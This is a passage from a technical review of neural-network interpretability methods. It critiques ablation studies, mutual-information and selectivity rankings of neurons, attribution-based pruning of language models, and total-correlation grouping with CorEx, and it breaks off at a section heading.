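Huang's two halves came from the same template, so their agreement shows that the ranking is repeatable on that kind of data, but not whether it holds on other kinds. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also requires them to be properly nested. The researchers tested the models on strings for which the rules give different answers. As an ablation, they made every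 attention head spread its weight evenly over all earlier tokens.

This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. It was calculated across whole models rather than components, so it doesn't measure how much a ranking of heads would change. Still, the result shows that a negligible effect on familiar data is weak evidence that a mechanism is unused on other data.

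The same experiment shows that a head can predict a behavior while working against it. Models with heads that tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Ablating one type of these heads lowered accuracy measured against the nesting rule, which indicates that they supported the rule. Ablating another type raised accuracy, even though those heads were just as good a sign that a model followed the rule. An unsigned dependence score would not have distinguished the two types.

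### Backups and counterweights

Ablating one component at a time often makes components look dispensable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2019 experiment on the language model BERT in which most of its 144 attention heads contributed little when tested individually. Some of those heads may do little, while others may have backups, meaning other components that take over when they are removed.

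The best-documented case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three name movers reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. A single ablation therefore understates the influence of both groups, because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed and have little to do when they are present.

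To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase:

score(u) = effect of removing u after the name movers − effect of removing u alone

This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.603 for single ablation. The result depended on which heads were removed: when the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUC fell to about 0.40. They also proved that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activity, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact network. Since a dependence score uses only the recorded activity, it would rate the two equally.

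Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on in response to damage. They propose that many were already working against the ablated component, and that removing it merely releases them. To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps between their values on a true statement and on its false twin. If a neuron normally has the value a, its midpoint between the twins is m, and the researcher sets it to v, the dose is

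λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps them. Suppose a neuron is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on both statements. Zero ablation gives −2 on the true statement, twice a full swap, and +2 on the false one, where it doubles the signal it should remove. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives doses near 1 or −1 at random.

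Of 81 later components, 68 responded linearly (contribution = constant + slope × dose), and 52 of those had a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. A head already known to suppress names was by far the strongest.

The two accounts can predict the same loss. Suppose a component adds 10 to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 4. A backup's contribution may have risen from 0 to 6, or a counterweight's from −6 to 0. Ablating the second component alone would distinguish them, because removing a backup has no effect, while removing a counterweight raises the margin by 6 unless the counterweight also makes a separate contribution that cancels this. If the second component is a counterweight, 4 is the first component's true net effect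 in the normal network, but if it is a dormant backup, 4 is the effect in a network that has started to work differently.

The evidence doesn't settle which account is more general. The straight lines hold only within the normal range of activity, two of the documented backup heads showed no measurable response, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may activate only after a removal. Their method also exposes a weakness of mean ablation, since for one of the two name movers they studied, the mean fell outside the two normal values in 40% of prompt pairs.

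### What a fair test needs

A dependence ranking deserves a test that could detect the influence it claims to find. At a minimum, that requires the following.

1. The right hook. Researchers should change a head before the output projection, and check in code that the other heads' values stay the same and that removing the hook restores the original output.
2. Held-out data. They should compute the scores on one set of examples and the effects on another, with a graded measure such as log-probability. A claim about other kinds of input needs examples of those kinds.
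3. Controls matched by layer and size. The random sets should contain as many components of the same type, from the same layers, and preferably cause equally large changes in activity. A claim about one task also needs a comparison with components selected for another.
4. Joint as well as single ablation. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations per prompt, but researchers can remove the top-ranked heads together and then measure the remaining ones again, which takes fewer than 144 more.
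5. More than one kind of ablation. Mean ablation suits a dependence score best, and zero ablation shows whether the score has missed a constant that the network needs. If a ranking fails only under zero ablation, such a constant is the first thing to look for.

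## Mutual information between one component and the answer

The simplest dependence ranking scores each component separately by its mutual information with the correct answer. Researchers first tested it on image classifiers, where the answer is one of a fixed set of classes and the components are neurons or, in convolutional networks, feature maps. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one learned filter produces as it passes over an image. Researchers usually ablate the whole grid at once.

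### The dispute over selective units

Much early work on image classifiers looked for units that respond to one kind of object. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks need such units. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each unit they computed a class selectivity,

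selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class for which that average is highest, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The score is 0 if the averages are the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one.

They then set each unit to zero and measured the increase in test loss. If networks relied on selective units, removing more selective units would increase the loss more. The rank correlation between selectivity and loss increase was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 network the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

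Selectivity and mutual information can rank neurons in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly five of them has one bit of mutual information with the class and a selectivity of 0.385, while a neuron that is on for exactly one class has 0.469 bits and a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information. It was also generally a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing a neuron, though there seemed to be some relationship in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

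Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Zeroing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the same layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when zeroed.

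The largest of 365 changes will often be sizeable by chance, so a control is essential. Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions in the layer's activity space and found smaller maximum losses than for individual units. They also confirmed the earlier finding that ablating highly selective units tended to cause smaller losses in overall accuracy. However, ablating those units caused larger losses in the worst-affected class. A simple classifier trained on the units' selectivity in three networks correctly predicted the worst-affected class for 38% of units in two other networks, compared with 0.3% for uniform random guessing.

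These results are compatible, because the two groups measured different effects. If there are 365 equally common classes and a neuron is on for exactly one of them, its mutual information with the class is 0.027 bits out of a possible 8.5. If ablating it ruins only that class, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.27 percentage points. The low score is consistent with this small overall effect, even though the neuron is highly selective and ablating it has a large effect on its one class. A ranking can therefore look useless because the score and the measured effect have different targets, such as all classes and a single class.

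Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. The selection used only measured accuracy, although later authors sometimes describe these units as the most informative. The experiment therefore shows that a few units can matter a great deal to one class, but it does not show that an information score would find them.

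Leavitt and Morcos later tested whether networks need to learn selective units, a question that ablating units in a trained network cannot answer. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they added a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need class selectivity and that learning it sometimes impairs them. This leaves open whether a score can rank the units of a given network, because that network may depend heavily on selective units that a differently trained one would do without.

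### Mutual information within and across layers

Amjad and colleagues tested mutual information more systematically, using small fully connected networks. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (clothing items in the same format) had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs. The CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. For every training setup, they averaged over 50 random initialisations on MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10. They computed the scores on validation images and measured the damage on separate test images.

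One study compared entropy, mutual information and KL selectivity, each computed from one bit per neuron (on or off). For each class, a KL divergence measures how much the neuron's distribution within that class differs from its distribution over all classes. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by class frequency, and KL selectivity is the largest of them. KL selectivity is therefore always at least as large as mutual information, and if either is zero, both are. KL selectivity gives a high score to a neuron that detects a single class, as does the selectivity measure of Morcos and colleagues.

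Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together in their MNIST networks with ReLU neurons. Removing the neurons with the lowest mutual information first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was slight in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but much greater in those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Removing neurons with low KL selectivity first did slightly less damage than random removal, but this advantage disappeared on FashionMNIST.

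Ranking each layer separately changed the result. In ReLU networks on all three datasets, removing neurons with low mutual information generally did less damage than random removal, and removing those with high mutual information did more. In these networks, the same scores were therefore useful for ranking neurons within a layer, though they had been misleading across layers.

This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined. Suppose a network has three neurons in each of two layers, with these invented values:

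| Neuron | Mutual information with the class | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a | 0.05 bits | 6 points |
| Layer 1, b | 0.10 bits | 8 points |
| Layer 1, c | 0.15 bits | 10 points |
| Layer 2, d | 0.40 bits | 1 point |
| Layer 2, e | 0.50 bits | 2 points |
| Layer 2, f | 0.60 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, the two orders agree perfectly and the rank correlation is 1. Across all six neurons, each neuron's two ranks differ by 3, so the squared differences add up to 54 and

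ρ = 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35) = −0.54

The trained networks had the same structure. Neurons in the first hidden layer responded to general features that individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer needed them to compute anything more specific. Neurons in the second layer were individually more informative, and there were more of them than the network needed. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to whole layers, because the same information can become easier to find in single neurons.

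Cumulative ablation makes the problem worse. Removing the three lowest-scoring neurons in the table removes the whole first layer. The second layer then receives the same input for every image, so the network always gives the same answer. Nearly the same thing happened in the dropout networks, where most first-layer neurons scored below every second-layer neuron. The error rose steeply as the number of removed neurons approached 100, the size of the first layer. Removing 100 neurons at random would leave about 50 in each layer. Part of the apparent failure of mutual information therefore comes from losing an entire layer, which would badly damage the network whatever that layer's neurons scored.

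Amjad and colleagues suggest that Simpson's paradox also reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. Combining layers probably explains some of the disagreement, because ablation did more damage in early layers in all three networks from the earlier study, and selectivity rose with depth in the two convolutional ones. But it cannot explain a negative correlation within a single layer, and Morcos and colleagues had also examined each layer separately. On CIFAR-10, they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and they found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later layers.

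Two other differences may explain the rest. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time when they compared damage with selectivity, so redundancy could hide much of a unit's contribution. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training. They found that it lowered the selectivity of feature maps and raised their mutual information with the class. When Amjad and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation and dropout, they too found no clear link between the scores and the damage, even within layers.

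### Where the ranking fails within a layer

Layer-by-layer ranking failed with sigmoid neurons as well as with batch normalisation. A sigmoid neuron's output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and in networks of these neurons the scores were very weakly related to the damage from ablation. Finer bins gave much the same ablation results in the sigmoid networks that Amjad and colleagues checked on FashionMNIST, so the weak relationship does not seem to come from recording each output as one bit, which discards most of its variation.

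Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, and removing the others had a negligible effect. Mutual information separated the two groups correctly, but any score that is zero for a neuron that never changes, such as entropy, would do the same. A fairer test is whether mutual information can rank the active neurons.

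The fourth layer of the same networks was highly redundant. The 100 highest-scoring neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet about 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify. The next 150 add nothing when the top 100 are present, but they could support classification if the top 100 were missing. The two OR copies pose the same problem on a smaller scale. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found units that did not matter when ablated alone. In experiments that Amjad and colleagues cite, removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

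In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, removing neurons in ranked order had much the same effect as removing them at random. The neurons there had high entropy but little mutual information with the class, which Amjad and colleagues take as a sign of synergy, as in an XOR. This is plausible, but they did not measure synergy, and the neurons could also have varied with image features unrelated to the class.

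Early layers may also give weak results because the class is the wrong variable to score against. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites an experiment by Ukita in which ablating units that responded strongly to edge orientation reduced accuracy more than ablating other units. Amjad and colleagues add that this held in shallow layers, while ablating filters in deeper layers had little overall effect. An edge detector may have almost no mutual information with "cat" or "truck" and still produce output that every later layer depends on.

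In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing neurons with low KL selectivity first did more damage than removing neurons at random, while removing those with low mutual information first did less. This may be because KL selectivity uses only each neuron's largest divergence across the classes. If one class is very easy to recognise, many neurons may have their largest divergence for that class and rank highest, so the neurons that distinguish the other classes are removed first. Amjad and colleagues propose keeping each neuron's divergence for every class, so that the selected neurons can cover all the classes.

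### Reading a property and using it

In language models, researchers often score neurons against a property of a word, such as its tense or grammatical number, instead of against the model's final answer. A common method is to train a probe, the small classifier introduced earlier, to predict the property Y from a set of neurons T. Its accuracy indicates how much information about the property can be read from those neurons. If the probe outputs probabilities, its expected loss on new data also gives a lower bound,

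I(T; Y) ≥ H(Y) − expected loss of the probe in bits

so a good probe proves that the information is present, while a bad one may only have failed to extract it.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three rankings of this kind on multilingual BERT, a model that represents each word at each layer by 768 numbers, which they call neurons. They tested 156 combinations of property, language and layer, covering 13 grammatical properties, nine languages and three layers.

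The linear ranking trains a probe on all the neurons and orders them by the size of their weights in it. The Gaussian ranking models the neurons' values as bell curves, one set for each value of the property, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the resulting classifier. The probeless ranking trains nothing. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, a neuron's score is

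r = |average activity on singular words − average activity on plural words|

With more values, the score is the sum of such differences over all pairs.

The probeless score ignores how much a neuron varies within each group. Suppose one neuron averages 10 on singular words and 12 on plural words, with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the higher score (2 against 1), but if the distributions are bell-shaped, it would distinguish singular from plural correctly only about 54% of the time, while the second would almost never be wrong. The probeless ranking should therefore do worse at finding neurons from which a property is easy to read.

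For small sets of neurons, the Gaussian ranking gave the best probe accuracy, and for larger sets the linear ranking did. The probeless ranking was usually behind both. These comparisons need care because a strong probe can compensate for a poor selection of neurons. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its own top choices. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives a sense of how weak this kind of test is. A probe for parts of speech reached 92% accuracy with 100 random neurons from BERT, compared with 95% to 98% with 100 neurons from any of the four ranking methods tested.

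To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed their values and let the remaining layers predict the word. Zero ablation was uninformative. In most combinations, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be set to zero without affecting the predictions, and no ranking stood out. So they tried a form of steering that they call translation, which moves the selected neurons towards their average for another value of the property:

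new value = old value + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. An intervention succeeded if the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" in place of "makes". Translating 50 neurons from the probeless ranking for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded on 37% of words, while zeroing the same neurons succeeded on none.

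The Gaussian ranking was the best for reading a property from a few neurons but the worst for changing it. Antverg and Belinkov give detailed results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender at three layers each. In eight of these nine cases, the Gaussian ranking had the lowest success rate or tied for lowest. The probeless ranking had the highest in five cases and the linear ranking in the other four, but the success rate of the probeless ranking never took more neurons to level off than those of the others. The linear and probeless rankings also did better than the Gaussian one in XLM-R, a second multilingual model.

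Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same. The conclusion is reasonable, but their test is biased towards the probeless ranking. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages. For a property with two values, that difference is the probeless score, so no other ranking can produce a larger total change with the same number of neurons. A multiplier of 8 may also push neurons far outside their normal range. A fairer comparison would give each selection the same total change. The experiment shows more clearly which neurons are effective for steering than which ones the model relies on in normal use.

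Agreement between rankings also doesn't show that they are correct. Fan and colleagues compared six methods by how much their top neurons overlapped and found that the probeless ranking agreed best with the others. They treat agreement as a signal that a selection is correct. But all six methods start from the same recorded activity and labels, so they could easily agree on neurons that the model never uses.

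### Scores that use activity and scores that use gradients

Recent searches for influential neurons in language models often use attribution, which draws on gradients as well as activity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, ranking feedforward neurons by an attribution score that needs one backward pass. They kept about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, and set the rest to their means, which preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of it.

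*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026) compares attribution with simpler scores across five language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The components are rows of weight matrices, each producing one number in an attention or feedforward block. Three of the scores use no gradients: the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output, and Wanda, which combines the weights with the typical size of the inputs. The two attribution scores are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the prediction backwards through the network, and integrated gradients (IG), which averages the gradient along a path from a zero baseline. A sixth score averages the LRP and IG ranks.

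The researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked rows, which should do little harm if the ranking is good, and separately the highest-ranked rows. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose normal perplexity on the test text is 10.6, the results were as follows:

| Score | Perplexity without the lowest 10% | Without the lowest 30% | Without the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 40,100 | 762,000 | 101 |
| Average weight | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 |
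| Wanda | 20,000 | 360,000 | 38,100 |
| Average output | 8,690 | 140,000 | 715,000 |
| LRP | 219 | 830 | 611,000 |
| IG | 18.3 | 98 | 653,000 |
| LRP and IG together | 16.2 | 66 | 3,260,000 |

Attribution scores were far better than the other scores at finding rows that the model can do without. In all five models, removing the lowest 30% of rows by any attribution score left perplexity below 1,000, while removing 30% by any other score or in random order left it above 48,000. But the model with a perplexity of 66 was still badly damaged, and its average accuracy on eight standard tests had fallen from 67% to 39%.

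Recorded activity does better in the last column. Removing the 5% of rows with the largest average output destroyed the model as thoroughly as removing the top 5% by LRP or IG, and the same was true of the two smaller Llama models. Average output therefore found rows that the model needs, but it also gave low scores to many others that the model needs just as much. Those missed rows matter more to someone who wants to delete the low-scoring rows than to someone who wants a short list of candidates.

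A score's repeatability did not indicate its quality, because a score can consistently measure the wrong quantity. When Eswar and colleagues computed the scores from 8 text samples instead of 128, the ranking by average output hardly changed (ρ = 0.994), the Wanda ranking changed even less, and the LRP ranking changed the most (ρ = 0.913).

All these rankings combine rows from every layer, the practice that made mutual information give misleading results in image classifiers. In a control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers removed as many rows from each layer as LRP would have, but chose them at random within the layer. Perplexity rose to 459, compared with 762,000 for rows chosen at random from the whole network and 830 for the rows LRP chose. LRP's advantage at this level of removal thus came entirely from how it divided the removals among layers. When the same test used IG's division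 among layers, perplexity was 1,301 for random rows and 98 for the rows IG chose, so IG's choice within layers helped considerably. The simpler scores might have done much better with a sensible quota for each layer.

Gemma 3 12B is an exception at low removal rates. Zeroing the 10% of rows ranked lowest by average output or by Wanda left its perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing those ranked lowest by LRP or IG raised it to 36 and 57, respectively. Many of the rows removed without raising perplexity were probably almost inactive, like the idle neurons in the CIFAR-10 networks, and activity alone is enough to find them.

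None of the scores in this audit measures dependence on an answer, so the audit doesn't show how well mutual information would have done. It does weaken the argument based on computing time, because computing the scores, including gradients, took less than 15 minutes per model on one GPU. Kadir and colleagues tested mutual information in language models, but they compared it with the effect of zeroing one dimension at a time. They did not compare it with cumulative ablation inside a single layer, the test on which mutual information did best in image classifiers.

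## Total correlation and the grouping of components

Some components, such as the two OR copies, show their effect under zero ablation only when they are ablated together, but a ranking of single components does not show which ones to group. A layer of 256 neurons contains 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples, far too many to ablate. Total correlation measures how strongly the members of a group of any size depend on one another, so researchers can use it to pick a few groups worth testing.

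### Dependence inside a group

Satosi Watanabe introduced the measure in 1960. For components X₁ to Xₙ, it is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

The joint entropy treats each combination of values as a single outcome. If the components are independent, it equals the sum of the separate entropies, and total correlation is zero. For two components, total correlation is the same as mutual information. It is also a KL divergence,

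TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = D( p(x₁, …, xₙ) ‖ p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ) )

which compares how often each combination occurs with how often it would occur if the components varied independently. Two copies of a fair bit, for example, show the patterns 00 and 11 half of the time each. Independent bits would show each of these patterns a quarter of the time, so the total correlation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure is not limited to linear relations. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data*, suggest that "total dependence" would describe it better.

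Now add the label Y to a group X. The sum of separate entropies grows by H(Y) and the joint entropy by H(Y | X). The difference is the mutual information I(X; Y), so

TC(X, Y) = TC(X) + I(X; Y)

The first term on the right is the dependence inside the group, and the second is what the group as a whole reveals about the answer. Four pairs of binary components show why the two terms need to stay separate:

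| Pair | TC within the pair | TC with Y included | Accuracy after zeroing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Y joined by OR | 1 bit | 2 bits | 50% |
| Independent bits whose XOR is Y | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| Copies of Y that nothing uses | 1 bit | 2 bits | 100% |
| Copies of an unrelated fair bit that nothing uses | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

Total correlation within the pair is zero for the XOR inputs, which the circuit needs, and one bit for the unrelated copies, which it doesn't need. Including Y gives both pairs the same total correlation. The two terms together distinguish these pairs, but they can't distinguish used copies of Y from unused ones.

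### Why larger groups have higher values

For activity recorded as continuous values, a common shortcut is to assume a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions. Rescaling a component doesn't change total correlation, so each can have a variance of 1. The entropy of one such component is ½ log₂(2πe), and the joint entropy of n of them is ½ log₂((2πe)ⁿ det R). Here R is the correlation matrix, with ones on its diagonal and the pairwise correlations everywhere else, and det R is its determinant. The constants cancel, which leaves

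TC = −½ log₂ det R

If every pair of n units has the same correlation ρ, the determinant of the correlation matrix is (1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For three units with pairwise correlations of 0.8, it is 0.2² × 2.6 = 0.104, and the total correlation is 1.63 bits. Adding a fourth unit with the same correlations changes the determinant to 0.2³ × 3.4 = 0.0272 and raises the total correlation to 2.60 bits, an increase of more than half, although every pairwise correlation is still 0.8.

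Adding a component to a group increases its total correlation by the mutual information between that component and the group. Mutual information is never negative, so enlarging a group cannot lower its total correlation, and no group can score higher than the whole network. Twenty units with pairwise correlations of 0.2 have a total correlation of 1.93 bits, more than three units with pairwise correlations of 0.8.

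One remedy is to divide the total correlation by n − 1, which gives 0.82 bits for the group of three and 0.10 bits for the group of twenty. In *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) record only whether each unit is on or off and divide the total correlation by the sum of the units' separate entropies. The result always lies between 0 and 1 but still depends on group size, since two copies of a bit score 0.5 and ten copies score 0.9. Comparing each group with random groups of the same size from the same layer is safer.

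Janik and Witaszczyk measured their normalised total correlation in the layers of ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network that classifies images. In the last block of layers, it fell throughout training on CIFAR-10, roughly in proportion to the number of passes through the training data raised to the power −0.24, a fall of about 42% between the 10th pass and the 100th. It was also lower in networks trained on harder datasets. The units in these layers thus switched on and off more independently as the network learned, so a low total correlation does not indicate that a layer does little.

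### Correlation Explanation

A normalised score still leaves the problem of which groups to score. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, describe an algorithm, CorEx, that finds groups without trying every combination. It rests on the idea that variables with a shared cause become independent once that cause is known. CorEx constructs such causes as latent factors, which are new variables computed from the recorded ones. The total correlation that a factor Z removes is

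TC(X) − TC(X | Z) = Σ I(Xᵢ; Z) − I(X; Z)

because conditioning on Z lowers each entropy in the definition by its mutual information with Z. Each factor has a small, fixed number of possible values (two in the original experiments). With several factors, each variable belongs to the group of only one, and CorEx maximises the sum of the amounts removed from the groups. It works as follows.

1. Give every recorded example a random label for each factor, and give every variable a random weight for each factor.
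2. Estimate the mutual information between every variable and every factor from these labels.
3. Shift each variable's weights towards the factor with which it shares the most information.
4. Relabel the examples by combining the evidence from all the variables about each factor's value, with each variable counting according to its weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the factors stop changing, then assign each variable to its most informative factor.

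The computation grows only linearly with the number of variables. But the result is a local optimum, so a different random start may produce different groups.

Suppose a layer has three neurons that copy one fair bit, two that copy a second, and one that is an independent fair bit. The separate entropies add up to 6 bits and the joint entropy is 3 bits, so the total correlation is 3 bits. A factor equal to the first bit removes 2 bits of the total correlation, and a factor equal to the second removes the remaining 1. The independent neuron shares no information with either factor, so CorEx can discard it. In real data from about 10,000 people's answers to a personality questionnaire, CorEx sorted the 50 statements into exactly the five groups the designers had intended, although nobody had specified the number of groups.

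The formula also shows that CorEx will miss synergistic groups. If the factor is the label Y, the total correlation removed is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit for the OR copies and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit for the XOR inputs. CorEx maximises this quantity, so it selects redundant groups instead. Ver Steeg and Galstyan say that their method preferentially keeps the most redundant information in the data. This suits a questionnaire, where several statements measure the same trait. In a neural network, the groups will tend to consist of components that can substitute for one another.

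### Local CorEx on a digit classifier

Components may depend on one another for some inputs and not for others. If two neurons are both on for every even digit and off for every odd one, they share one bit of information across all digits but none among images of fours, where neither varies. In *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, Kerby, White and Moon (2024) therefore divide the inputs into clusters before they look for groups of components. Their method, Local CorEx, reduces each input to about ten dimensions while keeping similar inputs close together, clusters the inputs, and runs CorEx on each cluster separately. The components that have the most mutual information with a factor form a group.

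One test of Local CorEx used artificial data from two sources with entirely different patterns of dependence, with 1,000 samples from each. The recovered groups were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every true member of a group above every non-member. Local CorEx scored 0.90, and ordinary CorEx on the pooled data scored 0.60. When the two sources had the same mean, so that clustering could not separate them well, both methods scored 0.61.

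For neural networks, Kerby and colleagues use a faster version, Linear CorEx, which assumes Gaussian activity and makes each factor a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. A Gaussian model contains only correlations between pairs, although they call the groups Linear CorEx finds higher-order interactions. For example, if three neurons carry two independent fair bits and their XOR, every pairwise correlation is zero and det R is 1, so the Gaussian formula gives a total correlation of zero instead of the true value of one bit.

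One of their experiments examines dropout, which should push a network to store the same information in several places. They trained pairs of MNIST classifiers from the same initial weights, one with dropout and one without. They then recorded each hidden layer's activity on a cluster of test images, mostly fours and nines, and added up the total correlation that the first five factors explained. These are averages over ten pairs of networks:

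| Hidden layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| First of two | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Second of two | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| First of three | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Second of three | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Third of three | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Total correlation rose with depth in both kinds of network, and dropout roughly doubled it in every layer after the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple features, such as clusters of pixels, which gain little from being spread over many neurons. A higher total correlation does not necessarily mean greater importance. Dropout trains a network to work without any particular neuron, so in the later layers a higher score probably goes with neurons that matter less individually. The rise with depth is consistent with this, because in the small MNIST classifiers of Amjad and colleagues, ablation did less damage in the second hidden layer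 than in the first.

Kerby and colleagues also tested groups by intervention. They ran Local CorEx on a hidden layer's activity together with the network's ten output scores, again on the cluster of fours and nines. They then deleted the neurons that shared the most information with a factor and measured accuracy on all 20 clusters of test images.

| Layer and factor | Neurons deleted | Images with the largest losses |
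|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, factor 1 | 50 (25%) | Fours and nines |
| First hidden layer, factor 2 | 50 (25%) | Fours, nines and sixes |
| Second hidden layer, factor 1 | 80 (40%) | Fours and nines |
| Second hidden layer, factor 2 | 50 (25%) | Little effect on any |

A network can lose 40% of a layer and still classify most other digits almost as well as before. Kerby and colleagues conclude that they can isolate groups of neurons that perform a particular task. A second set of deletions, based on a cluster of eights and threes, had similarly mixed results. Deleting one group of 50 neurons affected almost only eights, while deleting other groups reduced accuracy on several digits.

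However, the experiment doesn't compare these groups with random ones, so it can't show that grouping by total correlation contributed anything. *Learning Local Higher-Order Interactions with Total Correlation*, the shorter workshop version by Kerby, White and Moon, doesn't add this comparison. Disrupting neurons that are active mainly on fours and nines would do most damage on those digits however the neurons were selected, and choosing the 50 neurons that vary most on those images might work as well. Because the output scores were included, the factors partly reflect dependence on the answer, the I(X; Y) term, as well as dependence among the neurons. The experiment also used the same test images to find the groups and to measure the damage.

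Kerby and colleagues also tried a kind of steering. They took the average hidden activity for the fours and nines, adjusted each neuron's activity in proportion to its mutual information with a factor, and used a second network to turn the result back into an image. Changing the neurons tied to the first factor altered the curve at the top left of the digit, where a four differs from a nine. But mutual information has no sign, so this procedure raises or lowers all the neurons together, even if some normally rise with the factor and others fall. The image also depends on the second network, so it does not directly measure the classifier's behaviour.

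### Groups tested against random groups

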